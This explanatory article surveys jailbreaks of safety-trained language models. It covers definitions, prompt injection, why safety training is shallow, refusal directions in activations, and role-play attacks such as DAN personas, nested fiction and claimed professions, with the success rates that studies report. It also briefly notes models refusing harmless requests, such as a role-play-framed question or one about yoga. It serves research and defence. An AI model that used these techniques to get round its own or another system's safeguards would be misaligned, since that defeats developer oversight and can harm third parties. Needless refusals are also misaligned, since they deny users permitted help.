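# Jailbreaks of safety-trained language models: role-play, instruction override, and why signature scanners miss them

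## What a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input, usually ordinary text, that gets a safety-trained language model to produce something that its training or surrounding safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers train the models behind chatbots and coding assistants like ChatGPT and Claude to decline certain requests, such as for help making a weapon. Users have looked for ways around these refusals since the first such chatbots appeared. Many of the methods they found require no programming. An attacker might frame the request as fiction, or tell the model that its earlier instructions no longer apply. Most established computer security tools look for malicious code in files or known flaws in software, and a jailbreak may involve neither.

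### Tokens, prompts and refusals

A language model reads and writes tokens, short units of text (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) that the software represents as numbers. Given tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model computes the probability P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating these steps produces a reply of any length (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026, *Addition by Subtraction*).

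A prompt is the text the model starts from. In a chat product, it includes at least a system prompt, in which the developer sets the model's role and rules, and the user's message. A bank's system prompt might tell the model to answer questions about accounts and decline everything else. The software joins the two parts into a single string before the model processes either, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) includes this step in its description of the attack. Simon Willison, an independent developer who has written about these attacks since 2022, points out in *Prompt injection* (2025) that by the time text reaches the model, instructions and user input have become one list of integers that doesn't distinguish between them.

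Developers try to restore the difference by wrapping each part in tags that mark who wrote it. But Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models relied more on the style of a passage than on the tag around it, according to a summary by Willison (2026) in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*. When the researchers reworded attack text to remove its telltale style while keeping its meaning, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. Unlike an operating system, which enforces the boundary between an ordinary user and an administrator, a language model has only learned roughly where the boundary between developer and user tends to lie.

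Models also learn to refuse through training. A model trained only on web text has absorbed a good deal of harmful material and will reproduce it. Developers therefore train it further on examples of better and worse replies, where the better reply to a harmful request is a refusal. The model generates a refusal token by token, like any other answer, and no separate rulebook inside the model checks the request first.

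A deployed product usually has other safeguards around the model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, sorts these safeguards by the stage at which they act. A filter can screen the user's message before the model receives it. The system prompt can include safety rules, and further training can change the model itself. Some defences act during generation, for instance by steering the model away from unsafe continuations, and a last filter can check the reply before the user sees it. The filters are often safety classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block harmful exchanges.

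### The definition and the attacker

Formally, let f be the model and U the set of responses its developer wants it never to give. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request x, so that f(x) is outside U. The attacker rewrites x as a new prompt x′, and the jailbreak succeeds if f(x′) is in U. This definition follows Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, with slightly simpler notation.

It has a gap. Nothing in the condition ties the new reply to the old request. If an attacker wanted instructions for robbing a bank and got an obscene limerick, the limerick might well belong to U, but nobody would say that the attack had worked. Xu and colleagues close the gap with a judge, a function J that takes the reply and the *original* request and returns true only if the reply fulfils what the request was after. They keep x′ away from the judge on purpose, because the rewriting may have changed the request beyond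 recognition. Putting the two versions together, a jailbreak is a prompt x′ for which

f(x) ∉ U,  f(x′) ∈ U  and  J(f(x′), x) = true.

The first condition excludes cases where the model answers the plain request, because then there is no refusal to get past and the fault lies with the training rather than the wording. The set U records a developer's policy, and developers can draw it differently, so a reply that counts as a jailbreak on one company's model may be acceptable on another's. f is not strictly a function, because the software usually samples from the model's probabilities and the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of requests or attempts that the judge counts as successful.

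In the standard threat model, the attacker can do little more than send text and read the replies, which security researchers call black-box access. The attacker can learn from each refusal and try again, spread the attempt over several messages, or rehearse on another model. Some services also show the probabilities behind the chosen tokens. Xu and colleagues rule out access to the training data, retraining the model, and writing the opening words of the model's reply for it. A white-box attacker has a copy of the model and can inspect its internal workings while searching for a prompt. Only six of the 34 methods that the survey compares require access to the target's internals.

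In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and the company that runs the model is the party under attack, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. This is unusual in computer security, where the user is more often the victim. Any harm may fall on someone outside the conversation.

### The name, and what else goes by it

The word "jailbreak" comes from consumer electronics, where jailbreaking an iPhone means removing Apple's software restrictions so that the owner can install programs Apple has not approved. The analogy is loose. Jailbreaking a phone alters its software, and the change lasts until an update or a reset. An attacker jailbreaks a language model by finding an input to which it responds badly, which leaves the model unchanged for the next user.

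Jailbreaking spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By February 2023, the press was covering the DAN prompts, which ask the model to play a character without rules, and users were trading such prompts on public forums. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a count of 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord.

MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains several standard security reference lists, added "LLM Jailbreak" to *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in October 2023 and last revised the entry in May 2026. The current text describes an adversary who induces a model to "ignore, circumvent, or override its safety/alignment behaviors and/or guardrails" and so obtains outputs that it should withhold. MITRE lists nine common strategies, starting with instruction override and role-play. The entry treats a jailbreak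 mostly as a step towards another goal, such as extracting private information, writing malicious commands or misusing tools that the model controls. MITRE grades the technique "Realized", its label for attacks that have occurred in real incidents and not only in research.

MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, links attacks to the digital artifacts they involve, such as files or network traffic. Its page for the technique, *LLM Jailbreak*, lists no artifacts so far and includes an invitation to contribute some. The entry may just be unfinished, but the lack of artifacts is consistent with an attack that consists of prose.

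MITRE's definition is broader than the formal one above because it also covers attackers who modify the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and whoever has a copy can retrain or edit it until it stops refusing. The result resembles a jailbreak, but the method is more like jailbreaking a phone, because the change is permanent and the attacker needs no special prompt afterwards. The defences also differ, since a company that screens messages on its own servers can't screen what people type into a copy on their own computers.

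The two problems are still partly connected. A model's refusals can depend on a few thousand neurons, in which case disabling those neurons removes most of its safety training. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko therefore retrained four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba to spread refusal more widely through the network. This made the refusals much harder to remove, as intended, but the models also resisted a broad range of ordinary prompt attacks, although the retraining had included no examples of these. Refusals that can be removed with a few edits may therefore also be vulnerable to changes in a prompt's wording.

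### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection is the term people most often confuse with jailbreaking. Willison, who popularised it in September 2022, defined both terms in March 2024, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. By his definitions, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection attacks an application built on top of a model, and works only because the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt.

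In an example from Willison, a developer builds a translation app by placing an instruction to translate the following text into French ahead of whatever the user types. A user asks the model to forget the translation and write a Spanish poem about a pirate, and it does. This is prompt injection, because the model treated the user's text as an instruction instead of translating it. It is not a jailbreak, because nobody meant the model to refuse requests for such poems.

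Now suppose the app is for a primary school, and the developer adds a line to the system prompt forbidding pirates as a subject. If the user sends the same message and gets the same poem, the message has also defeated a safeguard, so it is both an injection and a jailbreak. Real cases of overlap have this form. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt. Willison gives the example of ChatGPT's connection to the image generator DALL-E 3, where written instructions restricted what pictures the system would make. Text that overrides such instructions also breaks the safety rules they contain. If someone coaxes a forbidden answer out of a model that has no developer's prompt, the attack is only a jailbreak, because there is nothing to inject into.

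In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in a web page or email that the model will later read. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox might find an email with instructions to forward the whole inbox elsewhere. The user is then the victim, and safety training may not cover the planted request, since forwarding email is a normal task for an assistant. Willison therefore warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks can miss prompt injections entirely.

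Some sources don't clearly separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. Real Python, a site for programmers, distinguishes them by what the attack targets rather than how it arrives. But it notes that the best-known list of risks in language-model applications, from the security organisation OWASP, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. MITRE gives each its own entry, but says that a user may inject prompts directly to generate harmful content, which is hard to tell from a jailbreak. The distinction is most useful when it shows who is attacking whom.

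### Refusals and external safeguards

A deployed system can block a request in several ways. The model may refuse it, or a separate classifier may block the user's message or the model's answer. These can look much alike to the user, but an attack that gets past one defense may still fail against the other. For example, a prompt may get the model to start a harmful answer that a classifier then cuts off halfway, or it may get past the classifier only for the model to refuse.

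Which of two models is safer can depend on whether they are tested alone or as part of a product with added safeguards. Anthropic's results for prompt injection, a related problem, are an example. In May 2025 the company tested three Claude models on attacks against agents that operate a computer, and Willison reproduces the results. Without additional safeguards, the older Sonnet 3.7 stopped 74% of attacks and the new Opus 4 stopped 71%. With them, Sonnet 3.7 stopped 88% and Opus 4 stopped 89%.

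Public arguments tend to confuse these questions. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off all customers to comply. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company described it as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that unlocks a particular kind of request and not a wide range of prohibited behaviour. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the government's report, rejected that description. By her account, which Willison quotes, the testers gave the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues. When Fable 5 refused, they asked it to fix the code, which it did. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test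 the repairs. Moussouris wrote that this was "not a guardrail bypass" but ordinary defensive work.

The formal definition helps locate the disagreement. The model refused one request and answered a reworded version, which shows only that it treats two similar requests differently. This does not show that an external classifier failed, and it is a jailbreak only if Anthropic meant the system to withhold the answer. Moussouris has a strong case that Anthropic did not mean it to withhold repaired code. The test scripts are harder to classify, because a script that checks whether a repair holds may have to trigger the original flaw, as an exploit must.

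## How safety training produces refusals and why rewording can defeat them

Safety training starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and adjusts its weights in several stages. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B. The base version produced harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the version Meta had trained for chat produced almost none.

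### From example refusals to written rules

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good replies, including refusals of harmful prompts, and train the model to imitate the replies. For a prompt x and a reply made of tokens y₁ to y_T, training lowers the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to each token of the example, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The formula is the same whether the example is a refusal or a cake recipe.

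Preference training uses comparisons instead of single examples. People judge which of two replies to a prompt is better, looking at qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on these judgements and then adjust the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A cheaper method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), works on the pairs directly. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko give its loss for a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻:

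L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preferences count. If y⁺ is a refusal and y⁻ a harmful answer, the loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely, relative to the reference model. For a harmless prompt, the preferred reply is usually the helpful one, so the same procedure also trains the model to comply.

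OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) added written rules to the process for the company's o-series models, which produce a passage of reasoning before they answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the steps. Developers place the relevant safety policy next to a prompt, and a reasoning model works through the policy and answers. A judge model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then delete the policy from the prompt and train on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to reason from rules that it no longer has in front of it. Reinforcement learning follows. For o3, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, changed the reward to

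r = h × s,

where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, both from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A refusal can still earn a good score if it gives reasons and suggests safe alternatives.

OpenAI made the change because refusals had proved sensitive to wording. In its example, a user asks for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the details even for the engineering version and offered general safety guidance. OpenAI also trained two otherwise matched models, one with each reward, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new reward was safer on requests that have both legitimate and harmful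 uses, and the two were about equally safe on openly malicious requests.

### Why a refusal is not a fixed rule

Even when developers start from a written policy, training produces a set of weights that make some replies more likely than others. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small open models on the policy reasoning of stronger ones and sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. In many of the cases where a single sample had been unsafe, more than half of the eight answers were safe.

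Because refusal is a learned tendency rather than a rule in program code, further training for an unrelated purpose can weaken it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same training raised the rate for Google's Gemma only from 1.8% to 2.0%. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods on harmless material such as school mathematics. After short training, all six left models about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks. With longer training, vulnerability rose fastest under ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and much more slowly under methods that restrict how much the model can change. Averaged over all training lengths, the differences were modest, with mean attack success for Llama-3.1-8B between 6.8% and 12.4% for every combination of method and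 subject.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the most influential account of why rewording works, proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, a prompt might ask the model to open its reply with enthusiastic agreement. The model tends to comply because that instruction is harmless in itself. A refusal is then a very unlikely continuation, because people who have just agreed to something rarely decline it in the next sentence.

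Mismatched generalisation occurs when safety training does not cover all the abilities a model learned in pretraining. Pretraining text is far more varied than the examples used in safety training. For instance, a model may have learned to read a text encoding from web pages, and so be able to follow encoded instructions, even though every harmful request in its safety training was in plain language.

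Wei and colleagues tested both ideas in 2023 on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 30 attack methods and 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests. The unmodified requests almost never worked. On GPT-4, the best combination of methods succeeded for 94% of the requests, and on each model, every request succeeded with at least one method.

Pairs of prompts that differ in one feature give more informative results. With GPT-4, asking for an agreeable opening worked on 22% of requests, compared with 6% for a neutral greeting. Forbidding the usual phrases of refusal worked on 25%, and reversing those rules worked on none. With 32 requests, these are differences of five and eight cases, so the sizes are rough, but both are in the direction that competing objectives predicts. For mismatched generalisation, the researchers compared models of different ability. Encoded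 requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 3% on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not read them, so GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to these requests.

Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the test, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them. It even refused a harmless question framed the same way, but other attack methods still worked. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not remove either cause of these failures, because the conflict between aims is built into the training objective and each new ability is another thing for safety training to cover.

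The models in that test are long out of use and its success rates are out of date, but the explanation has held up better, particularly mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for it from attacks that a model resists individually but not in combination. The o3 example extends the idea to two plain-English requests that differed mainly in how openly they suggested a harmful purpose.

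The competing-objectives explanation needs more revision. If a reward adds helpfulness and safety scores together, a sufficiently helpful answer can make up for being unsafe. OpenAI multiplies the two scores instead, which rules this out during training. But the reward applies only to the prompts developers include, so the conflict can reappear on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, where it becomes a problem of generalisation. The two causes are also hard to separate from outside, because an elaborate role-play prompt both gives instructions and differs from the training examples. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair of explanations "a prominent hypothesis". Wei and colleagues had only indirect evidence because they could not inspect the companies' models. Researchers with open models have since been able to measure what safety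 training changes.

### Shallow safety training

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues suspected that these openings accounted for most of the model's safety. They tested this on the base model, which had no safety training, by starting its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", and its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal, once begun, usually continues. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by changing only the first few words of a reply.

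To find out whether it does, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a request x and a harmful answer y, the divergence at position k is

D_k = Σ_v π_safe(v | x, y_<k) · log [ π_safe(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) ],

where y_<k is the answer up to that point and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D_k is zero if the safety-trained model and the base model make identical predictions. Averaged over the 330 instructions, it was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

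Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully in 42.1% of cases. A prompt that gets the model to open its answer agreeably has much the same effect. Shallow alignment may therefore explain one of Wei and colleagues' main examples of competing objectives.

Training data partly explain why safety training mostly changes the start of a reply. People don't naturally write examples in which the assistant starts to give harmful instructions and then breaks off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded only on replies it generates, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it seldom generates a harmful opening that could be penalized. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. If the base model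 already gives the next token of a half-finished refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction at that point, which governs how much training can change it, is provably smaller than C√(2ε) for some constant C. Training therefore changes little there, and the changes concentrate at the start. In the paper's measurements, the probabilities rose to only about 0.5, which is high for open-ended prose but well short of the near-certainty the proof assumes, so the result describes real models only loosely.

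As a remedy, Qi and colleagues wrote the unnatural examples themselves. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal r after the first k tokens of the harmful answer h, lowering −log π(r | x, h_≤k). Half the time k was zero, and otherwise it was a random number up to 100. They mixed in harmless instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. The divergence at later tokens rose, and attack success rates fell:

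| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general quality fell slightly, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, the comparison covered only attacks that work by getting the reply past its opening words, not role-play or persuasion. Lyu and colleagues also argue that depth is the wrong target, because a reply can turn harmful at any point, even after a long refusal. They would train models to recover wherever that happens.

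### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Another line of research looks at activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes each token. Together, the activations at one position form a vector with thousands of entries. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these vectors over harmful requests, averaged them again over harmless ones, and subtracted:

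r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

In each of 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, researchers found a direction in the model's activations that tracked refusal. A prompt's activations can lie more or less far along this direction, which gives a refusal signal of varying strength. Strengthening the signal made models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga, and suppressing it made refusals of harmful requests rare, so the signal influences refusal. Some automatically generated suffixes that jailbreak models also weaken the signal, which shows that an attacker's prompt can affect it.

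According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that whole families of directions, not just one, can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven sets of prompts, including dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each set had its own direction, and the similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

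Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined whether a signal for refusal is also a signal for harm. At the last token of the user's request, the model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. To test whether the two signals had different effects, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal switched the model's answer from no to yes, while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at no. With some jailbreaks, the harmfulness signal stayed high while the refusal signal fell.

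The distinction between the harmfulness and refusal signals helps to sort attacks. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B during successful jailbreaks. DAN role-play prompts lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, roughly as competing objectives would predict. Requests disguised as computer code lowered both, as expected if safety training had never covered that form. Automated rewriting of the request lowered the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model answered anyway. This last result is hard to explain if the refusal signal determines whether the model refuses.

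Chua and colleagues also found that the harmfulness signal returned after the model had started writing its harmful answer, strongly for role-play and rewriting and more weakly for code. They trained the models so that the two signals rise together, both in the prompt and during the reply, and average attack success fell by a factor of about 4.7 in each model.

These readings may partly reflect vocabulary. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites an argument by Li and colleagues that a difference of averages taken at the end of a request can reflect the request's words rather than its meaning. The concern applies to Chua and colleagues, who drew their harmful and harmless prompts from separate collections written for different purposes. Zhao and colleagues' added question provides better evidence, because changing the signal changed the model's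 answer about harm. This uncertainty also matters for safety classifiers that read activations.

### Reasoning models

Most of this evidence comes from open models that answer at once, while the leading systems now reason first. When a model works through a policy before answering, safety training can act on many more tokens, and the shallow pattern is not inevitable. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) repeats the KL measurement on a model trained to reason about safety and finds high divergence along the whole output for harmful requests but little for ordinary ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, keeping the change near the start of the output but replacing the stock apology with a short assessment of the request that ends in an explicit decision. If both approaches work, the role of the early tokens may matter more than how many of them training changes.

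Reasoning models can also fail much later than the shallow account suggests. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the score stayed high throughout the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, including Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small share of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. Switching off 3% of them brought attack success below 10%. In the poorly aligned models, the activations indicated a refusal during the reasoning, but the answer didn't reflect it. This is closer to the gap between harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues measured than to the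 shallow account's thin layer of apologetic openings.

Deeper training also leaves some of the base model's behaviour in place. Pathmanathan and Huang found that unsafe answers from their policy-trained models diverged less from the base model than safe answers did, as if the model had reverted. They therefore sampled eight answers and picked the one whose internal state least resembled the base model's. Attack success fell by 28% to 35% on average across three tests, though scores on mathematics and general knowledge also dropped, by 7.6% and 11.4%. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, who spread refusal across more of the network, report that models given reasoning-based safety training still relied on a small set of neurons, so a change that extends through the whole reply can evidently still depend on few components.

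Reasoning does not close the gap in coverage either. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both refused every harmful request that was stated outright, but they refused less reliably when they had to infer the same kind of harmful aim from fragments scattered through a long document.

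## Role-play attacks

A role-play attack asks the model to speak as someone else, or to treat the conversation as a situation where its usual rules don't apply. Most examples have three parts: a character for the model to play, a setting that explains why this character has no restrictions, and a harmful request inside the setting. The request can be in plain language, and a model that would otherwise refuse it may answer in character.

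Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, write the attack as x = T(p, q), where q is the harmful request, p is the persona text (speaker and setting together) and T is a template that joins them. Because p does not depend on q, one person can write a persona and thousands of others can attach their own requests to it. The success rate of a persona is an average over harmful requests,

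ASR(p) = E_q [ unsafe(y) ],  with y drawn from π(· | p, q),

where unsafe(y) is 1 if the judge finds the reply y unsafe and 0 otherwise. A persona with a high score across many kinds of request is a universal jailbreak.

### Alter egos, stories and claimed professions

In the best-known variant, the user tells ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character whose main trait is that OpenAI's rules do not bind it. The user then puts questions to DAN instead of to ChatGPT. The early prompts mostly repeated at length that DAN had no rules, and some added a game in which the character lost points for refusing.

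In other prompts, the user requests fiction, such as a scene, a dialogue or a game, in which a character explains the forbidden topic. In a nested version, the story contains another setting, such as a simulated computer or a story that a character is writing, and the user places the request in the innermost one. Each layer makes the answer look less like advice to the user, but a reader can still use the instructions if they are accurate.

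A user may also claim a profession or an authorised task, for example by saying they are a doctor, or a penetration tester hired to break into a company's systems and report the weaknesses. Developers often want the model to help such people, so it can answer without pretending to be anyone else or setting its rules aside. Unlike the DAN persona, which is plainly fictional, the claimed role may be real, and the model usually cannot tell from the text whether it is.

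Attackers mix these variants with each other and with other methods, including persuasion and gradual escalation over several messages.

### The forum prompts of 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts shared online. The researchers collected prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They classed 1,405 of the 15,140 prompts as jailbreaks, relying mostly on the tags users gave their posts. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with each other almost perfectly. Most contributors were amateurs, and 79% of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak did so only once. Another 28 accounts refined their jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

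Shen and colleagues counted the single-character edits separating each pair of prompts, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used a clustering algorithm to group them into families. Later work cites the resulting 131 clusters as "jailbreak communities", but they are groups of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. Nine in ten were small and lasted 42 days on average, while the 11 largest lasted about 208 days. The first prompt in the original DAN family appeared on 8 January 2023 and the last on 11 October. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's repeated fixes ended it.

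DAN's successors were more elaborate. One family combined a fake developer mode with an instruction override and false claims about what the model knew. Its prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the original DAN family. Another family used two speakers, one giving the normal answer and the other contradicting it. Others set up a fictional virtual machine or declared the conversation an exception to the usual ethical rules. The correlation between prompt length and success was weak and not statistically significant.

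Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 large families with 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and repeated each combination five times. These are some of the success rates for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5:

| Category | No jailbreak | Average prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | 100% |
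| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| All 13 categories | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

The overall averages understate the effect, because the model already answered most questions in some categories without a jailbreak. Political lobbying was one of these, and the prompts slightly lowered the success rate there. In one case, the model was playing a character with a crude, narrow purpose and refused to write campaign emails because they fell outside that purpose. Results for illegal activity and malware are better evidence, since an average forum prompt raised the success rate from under 10% to more than half. GPT-4 was no more resistant, with the same overall average of 68.5%.

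The prompts worked about equally well on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. On the November version, average success fell to 10.3%, and the best prompt's rate fell to 47.7%. That version also refused to add 1 and 1 when the question was inside a blocked prompt, so the researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the prompts themselves. Small wording changes weakened the suspected safeguard. Typos in 10% of the words raised the best result back to 85.7%.

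These models and most of the exact prompts are no longer in use, but small open models are still somewhat vulnerable to such prompts. On a test set based on Shen and colleagues' work, Li and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 33% of prompts and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to 13%. Both models are from 2024. On eight other sets of harmful requests, which didn't use a persona, Qwen's rate was at most about 6%.

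Leading systems are harder to attack, and a copied persona is unlikely to be enough. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that stronger safeguards have pushed attackers towards increasingly complex jailbreaks. Some of these still use an alter ego. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the security company SPLX reported success with a DAN-like character combined with disguised text, according to SecurityWeek. Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team has found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it examined, though they now take far more work. Failure First's *What happens when you test a 2022 DAN prompt* describes a direct comparison of attacks from 2022 onwards on models up to frontier scale. The most surprising finding was how badly automated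 classifiers had measured the results, so any single success rate for old prompts on new models needs some caution.

### The assistant as one character among many

Competing objectives partly explain why personas work, since an instruction to stay in character conflicts with the training to refuse. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. A base model learns to continue text by many kinds of speakers, and later training teaches it to play one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. If refusing is part of that character, a prompt that gets the model to play someone else may also stop it from refusing.

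To test this, the researchers looked for the assistant's place among the characters that a model can play. They used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles with another model's help, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. The researchers used a judge model to discard replies that didn't express the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get one vector per role.

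Principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, gave a similar first direction in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay at one end, and bards, ghosts and similar figures at the other. The model's default voice lay almost at the extreme end, beside the consultants. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "assistant axis" directly as

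v = mean(default replies) − mean(role vectors).

The axis is computed with the same subtraction of averages that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal, applied to characters instead of requests. Part of the axis seems to predate safety training. When the researchers pushed base models along it, the models increasingly completed sentences about themselves the way therapists, consultants and other helpful people would.

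One study used 1,100 jailbreak prompts from an earlier collection, each assigning the model a persona likely to go along with a particular kind of harmful question. The models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time without the persona and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with it. The judge counted a character's objectionable opinions as harmful, as well as practical instructions, so these figures don't measure how often the models gave dangerous instructions. Pushing the models' activations towards the assistant persona lowered the rate substantially. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, such as suggesting a boycott when the persona called for sabotage.

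Position on the axis also moderately predicted harmful replies. The researchers had Qwen answer an innocent question in each of the 275 roles, and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply lay from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The choice of role also mattered separately. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Distance from the assistant therefore seems to make harmful behaviour possible but not certain.

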